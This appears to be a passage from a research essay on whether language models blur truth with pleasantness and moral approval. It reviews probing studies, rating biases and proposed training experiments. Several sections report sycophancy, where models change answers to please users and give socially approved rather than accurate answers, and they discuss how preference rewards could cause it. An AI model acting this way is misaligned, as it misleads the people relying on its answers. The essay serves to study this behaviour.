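Each disease appears equally often in true and false sentences, pleasant and unpleasant ones, and affirmative and negated ones, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the name of a disease, the word "not" or a grim tone. Researchers would need hundreds of such sets on varied subjects. They would also need people to confirm how pleasant the sentences are, and tests to confirm that the model gets the facts right.

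The researchers would first read the activations at the end of each statement, with no question before or after it. Because the set is balanced, the cosine between the truth and valence directions would fairly measure their overlap. The researchers could judge the size of that cosine by comparing it with the cosine between two truth directions fitted to statements on different subjects.

Researchers would next add a question and read the model's activations again just before it answers. If truth and valence overlapped only at this second point, the model would be combining them when it forms a verdict, not when it represents the statement. Adding misconceptions that the model accepts would show whether the truth direction tracks what is true or what the model accepts as true.

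Finally, they would push the activations towards the pleasant end of the valence direction while asking about the same statement in two ways. The main accounts predict different answers:

| Account | "Is this correct?" | "Is this incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and truth share an axis | More "yes" | More "no" |
| Valence makes the model more inclined to affirm | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| Valence is separate from both | No change | No change |

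Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, and varying which label stands for "yes" from trial to trial, would show whether any extra "yes" answers came from the word itself or from the act of affirming.

Testing moral goodness requires another set of statements, in which it varies independently of pleasantness. Cho and colleagues did something similar by adding pleasant clauses to descriptions of immoral acts and unpleasant clauses to descriptions of moral ones. Doing the same with true and false reports of real acts would show whether an overlap with truth came from how pleasant an act sounds or from how right it is.

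## Whether the mixing comes from pretraining or from later training

Lu and colleagues tested the valence-assent axis only in instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced it. Cho and colleagues compared models before and after tuning but did not test truth, so their results apply to truth only by analogy. If pretraining makes a model confuse a good deed with a good sentence, it could plausibly also make the model confuse a good deed with a true statement.

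### Morality in ratings of grammar and price

Besides the 68 sentences in which morality varies independently of grammar, Cho and colleagues wrote 68 in which it varies independently of price. They used the same 17 acts and added a background object at four price levels. In one group, the narrator donates a kidney and notices the nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe. Each model rated ten randomly chosen sentences at a time on one quality, from −10 to 10, and repeated this 100 times.

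Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people's ratings. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no errors and people rated it 8.22. A sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water contains an error, and people rated it 4.95, but the model rated it 9.29.

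| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Economic ratings with the model's moral ratings | Economic ratings with retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Morality influenced Gemma 3 27B's grammar ratings much more than its economic ratings, while the reverse was true for GPT-5.4 nano. Recent closed models rated grammar well, but the older GPT-3.5 did not. Its grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with people's moral ratings, higher than for any open model in the study.

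The influence ran almost entirely from morality to the other ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated with people's moral ratings at 0.97 and with people's grammar ratings at only 0.06. If the model used one blended quantity for both judgments, bad grammar should have lowered its moral ratings too. The pattern looks more like moral information influencing other judgments.

To test this, Cho and colleagues changed the activations while the models were giving their ratings. If *d* is the morality direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is an activation, the new activation is

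*h*′ = *h* − 2(*d*·*h*)*d*

Subtracting (*d*·*h*)*d* once removes the moral component, and subtracting it twice reverses it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal raised the correlation between economic ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and brought grammar ratings closer to people's. Moral information therefore interferes with these judgments. But removing the component once did not reliably change even the moral ratings, so it is less clear that deleting the direction would fix the problem.

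When the models reasoned step by step before rating, the correlation between morality and grammar fell to between 0.06 and 0.16 in all 11 models that had shown the effect. Giving them example ratings instead raised it in 10 of the 11, to 0.72 in Qwen2.5 7B. These models can evidently judge grammar separately from morality, but often don't when they answer immediately.

The economic results are harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious what "economic value" means for a sentence about a kidney and a watch. When a revised prompt defined it as what something would cost to buy, regardless of moral or emotional connotations, the correlation with morality remained significant in only 5 of 19 models, and in OLMo 3.1 32B it fell from 0.89 to 0.01. Cho and colleagues also compared these ratings with retail prices and had no human ratings of the same sentences. The evidence for more overlap in models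 than in people is therefore much stronger for grammar than for economic value.

### Moral content or pleasantness

Good deeds are usually pleasant to read about, so a general bias towards pleasant text might explain the effect. Cho and colleagues tested this with morally neutral scenes that ranged from sinking into a hot bath to finding a decomposing rat. As before, they added grammatical errors or priced objects, but they asked the models to rate pleasantness instead of morality.

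Pleasantness predicted grammar ratings less well than morality did in all 11 models, with an average correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.37. Only one of the 11 correlations for pleasantness was significant, and Cho and colleagues conclude that moral content drives the effect. The result counts against a simple positivity account. But with 68 sentences, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be significant, and all 11 were positive, so pleasantness could well have a real effect about half as large as morality's.

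Some sentences added pleasant details to immoral acts and unpleasant details to moral ones. On these sentences, Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.38, or 0.30 after a statistical adjustment for pleasantness. The added details only partly separated morality from pleasantness. The two still correlated at 0.57 in ratings by Claude Opus 4.8, which was used in place of human raters.

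Pleasantness does better for price. It correlated significantly with economic ratings in 8 of the 19 models and predicted them better than morality did in three: Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.4 nano. In GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model, the correlations were 0.49 for pleasantness and 0.46 for morality, so the effect there needn't be about morality.

The surveys of human text counted pleasant words, so they do not easily explain an effect of morality beyond pleasantness. That effect could come from the ambiguity of "good" or from developers' efforts to train models not to help with wrongdoing. Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasize moral judgment more rigorously than other kinds, which would help explain why the influence runs mostly one way.

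### Models before and after tuning

Cho and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. They used the models' activations because base models are poor at following rating instructions. They measured each sentence's position along the directions for morality, grammar and price, then correlated the positions.

Both versions of all three models showed significant correlations between morality and grammar, and between morality and price, so pretraining is enough to produce some overlap. The main caveat is that a base model's training text can include chat transcripts or answers written by an earlier assistant, and the model may have picked up some effects of post-training from any such text.

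Post-training changed the overlap by very different amounts. The table gives the difference between the two versions' correlations at the layers Cho and colleagues report.

| Model | Difference for morality and grammar | Difference for morality and price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 1.07 | 1.31 |

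Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by more than 1 only if they have opposite signs. At those layers of Mistral-Small, morality and grammar were therefore positively correlated in one version and negatively correlated in the other. The same was true of morality and price. This is a much bigger change than strengthening or weakening an existing overlap.

The sign of a correlation can also change between layers of a single model. In the tuned Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between morality and price was 0.37 at an early layer and −0.80 at layer 17. The base and tuned versions both show the overlap, but their patterns may be quite different, and comparing them at one layer can't show what post-training did to the whole model.

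Longer pretraining should reduce the mixing if the additional text contains more examples that separate morality from grammar. Models pretrained on more tokens did tend to mix morality and grammar less (correlation −0.71). But Cho and colleagues say that the Qwen3 family appears to drive this result, and those models may also differ from the others in post-training. The number of tokens had almost no relation to the mixing of morality and price (−0.06), and model size had almost no relation to either kind of mixing. Models from the same family tended to show similar amounts of mixing, which is consistent with an effect of training methods but doesn't show whether it comes from pretraining or later training.

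*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fitted probes to 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, covering roughly the first 76 billion tokens of pretraining. The table shows when average accuracy across the layers first reached 70%.

| What the probe distinguished | Example | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 1,000 |
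| Tone | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 |
| Morality that depends on context | bread for a "hungry" or "wealthy" stranger | 5,000 |
| Grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 |

A model can therefore represent tone and morality long before post-training begins. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the order mostly reflects how easily each distinction can be detected from individual words. But the third probe relied on more than individual words. In the finished base model, a probe trained on three kinds of context-dependent sentence was 85% accurate on a fourth, compared with 60% for a classifier that only counted words. Reblitz-Richardson did not probe for truth or measure the angles between the directions.

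Two other comparisons concern truth more directly, and both suggest that post-training changes how a model handles agreement. Ying and colleagues used truth probes trained on other statements to detect answers that a model had changed to please a user. The probes scored 0.74 in two base Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

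Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves this kind of lying away from other falsehoods, which would be separation rather than mixing. The probe directions did become less similar. But a lower score could also arise if agreeing with the user now raised the truth reading and partly hid the falsehood. Researchers could test this second explanation by checking whether the truth reading rises when the model agrees with a user who is right.

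*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which move information between tokens. The heads that carry a stated opinion towards the answer already do so in the base model. After tuning, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect, 0.116 compared with 0.051. The heads that retrieve the model's own answer hardly changed. In this model, pretraining seems to have supplied the mechanism for agreeing, and post-training gave other people's opinions more weight.

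### How rewards could join truth and approval

Post-training could cause a model to mix truth and approval by rewarding both. Cho and colleagues suggest that post-training encourages a model to represent outputs similarly when they lead to similar rewards.

Suppose half of a model's draft answers are true, half are pleasing, and the two traits are independent. A rater compares two drafts at a time, gives each a point for being true and another for being pleasing, and prefers the one with more points. If they tie, the rater tosses a coin.

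| Answers out of 16 | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True and pleasing | 7 | 1 |
| True only | 4 | 4 |
| Pleasing only | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 7 |

Among the preferred answers, 64% of the pleasing ones are true, compared with 80% of those that aren't pleasing, which were usually preferred because they were true. The training data for a model that only learned to imitate preferred answers would therefore have a slight negative correlation between pleasing people and being right.

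Training directly on preferences has a different effect. A reward model (a second model that scores answers) can predict which answer will win from the total number of points alone, and truth and pleasingness count equally towards that total. The chatbot is then trained to raise the total. A blended quantity of the kind the mixing view describes would help it do this, although it could also become more accurate and more agreeable through separate mechanisms. Such a quantity would not help when rewards depend only on a checkable answer, as in many mathematics problems.

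### Models that give the approved answer

If post-training teaches models to seek approval, it should lead them to favour answers that make the speaker look good. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding when people do it in surveys. Several recent studies find it in language models and often suggest post-training as a possible cause.

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three instruction-tuned models play 5,441 survey respondents with realistic mixes of age, race, politics and other traits. The models chose socially approved answers more often than real Americans had. The researchers suspect that this comes largely from developers' efforts to suppress harmful stereotypes, but they did not test base models. The approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on every question with a clear approved side,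 so a political lean could produce some of the same results.

Asking Llama-3.1-8B what "this respondent" would think reliably brought its answers closer to those in the real survey. This suggests that the model had some information about what people actually think but was less likely to use it when asked directly.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gave nine models 50 invented personalities and had them complete a personality questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the scores shifted strongly towards desirable traits. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements. Because the models were told to make a good impression, a large shift partly reflects how well they followed the instruction. The results show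 that the models can tell which answers people approve of, but don't show whether they give those answers unprompted.

In the broadest of these studies, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores. Models at one end of this component agreed more readily with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the other end agreed more readily with statements that would make a person look good.

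Three raters scored 289 of the statements on six properties, including pleasantness and social desirability. When all six were analyzed together, social desirability clearly predicted a statement's place on the component, but pleasantness did not. This resembles the finding that moral content predicts grammar ratings better than pleasantness does. In both cases, people's approval seems to matter more than pleasantness.

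Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that post-training produced the component, since companies may train models both to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They doubt that companies intend this result, because models from the same company differ so much. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of any model; the highest score was 8.05. An unintended side effect of post-training would fit these differences, and they propose testing for one with the saved checkpoints of open models.

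These studies all measured answers, which can't show whether a model represents people too favourably or only describes them that way. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this in Gemma 4 12B with a story about Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided. The model rated Bauer's possible motives, and probes read the same motives from its activations just before each answer. The table gives the results when Bauer reports the fraud within the clinic, on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 the level for texts that state an opposing one.

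| Motive | Reading from the activations | The model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model rated Bauer's good motives much higher than the levels read from its activations. For his bad motives, both the ratings and the readings were low, so the model doesn't seem to have hidden a suspicion of malice. It could attribute malice when given a reason. In a parallel story about an insurance employee, the model named a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in at most 1% of its free-text explanations, but in at least 55% once a sentence gave the employee a grudge. People who read the original story named such a motive in about 8% to 16% of their answers, depending on what the employee did.

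Wu and Shi could not establish whether post-training adds the extra virtue that appears between the activations and the answer. They tried to check with the base model, but its ratings differed by only about 0.5 points on a six-point scale between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite, compared with more than 2 points in the tuned model. The base model's activations contained no stronger signal of intent to harm than the tuned model's, so there is no sign that post-training erased one.

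### Training on text with a chosen link

A direct test of the pretraining explanation would train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ in how strongly pleasantness goes with truth. Invented people and places would make good subjects, because the researchers could decide which claims about them are true. They could write pleasant and unpleasant claims of both kinds, then mix them in these proportions:

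| Statements out of 100 | True, pleasant | True, unpleasant | False, pleasant | False, unpleasant | Correlation of truth and pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive link | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 0.4 |
| No link | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Negative link | 15 | 35 | 35 | 15 | −0.4 |
| Positivity bias only | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 0 |

Each true claim would need to appear more often than any single false alternative and share documents with other true claims. Otherwise, learning which claims are true would not help a model predict the text. The researchers would keep the corpus length and the share of negated sentences the same across versions, and train several models on each version to see how much results vary by chance.

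Researchers would then measure the angle between the truth and valence directions on new statements in which truth and valence are independent. If models learn the mixture from correlations in text, the directions should overlap after the first corpus, point partly in opposite directions after the third, and be roughly at right angles after the other two. If the fourth corpus also produced an overlap, positivity bias would contribute to the mixing on its own. An equal overlap after all four would have to come from something the corpora share, such as the meanings of their words.

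*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same clean text plus toxic text making up between 0 and 25% of the total. As the toxic share grew, the models became steadily better at detecting toxicity. Adding unpleasant text can therefore help a model tell kinds of text apart, but the experiment did not vary how the toxic text related to truth.

Reblitz-Richardson took an early OLMo-2 1B checkpoint and trained copies of it on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin's writings. Moral probes reached 74% to 75% accuracy in all three. But after training on the repeated statements, it took less random noise in the activations to make the probe fail. Correcting for the size of the activations shrank this difference considerably. Researchers who compare corpora by probe accuracy alone could easily miss a change like this, so they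 should also measure angles and the effects of steering.

### Following one model through both stages

The other experiment would follow a single open model from its first pretraining checkpoints to its final tuned version, testing it on the same balanced statements at each step. If the overlap was already present at the end of pretraining and then stayed the same, that would suggest it came from the text. The rewards would be the more likely source if it appeared only when the model began training on people's preferences. The overlap might also appear early and fade as the model learned more facts, which researchers would miss if they compared only finished models.

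Studying the pretraining half takes little compute for a small model. Reblitz-Richardson ran the full set of experiments, including some on a larger model, on one laptop in about six hours of computing time. The OLMo family is a convenient choice because its developers release many checkpoints and because OLMo 3.1 32B mixed morality with both grammar and price. But that mixing almost disappeared under clearer definitions, so Qwen2.5 7B would be better for studying a robust effect if its developers released the same material.

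Researchers should take the readings without a question or chat formatting, and fit new probes at every checkpoint. A direction can rotate during training, and an old probe would then lose accuracy even if the model still separated truth from valence.

To find out which part of post-training contributes to the overlap between truth and approval, researchers could train three copies of one base model, rewarding the first only for correct answers, the second only for agreeable ones and the third for both. A fourth copy would train for just as long on neutral instructions, since any further training changes the activations somewhat. If only the third copy developed the overlap, the combination of rewards would be responsible. Repeating this with base models from each of the four corpora would show whether rewards create the overlap or strengthen one that the text had already produced.
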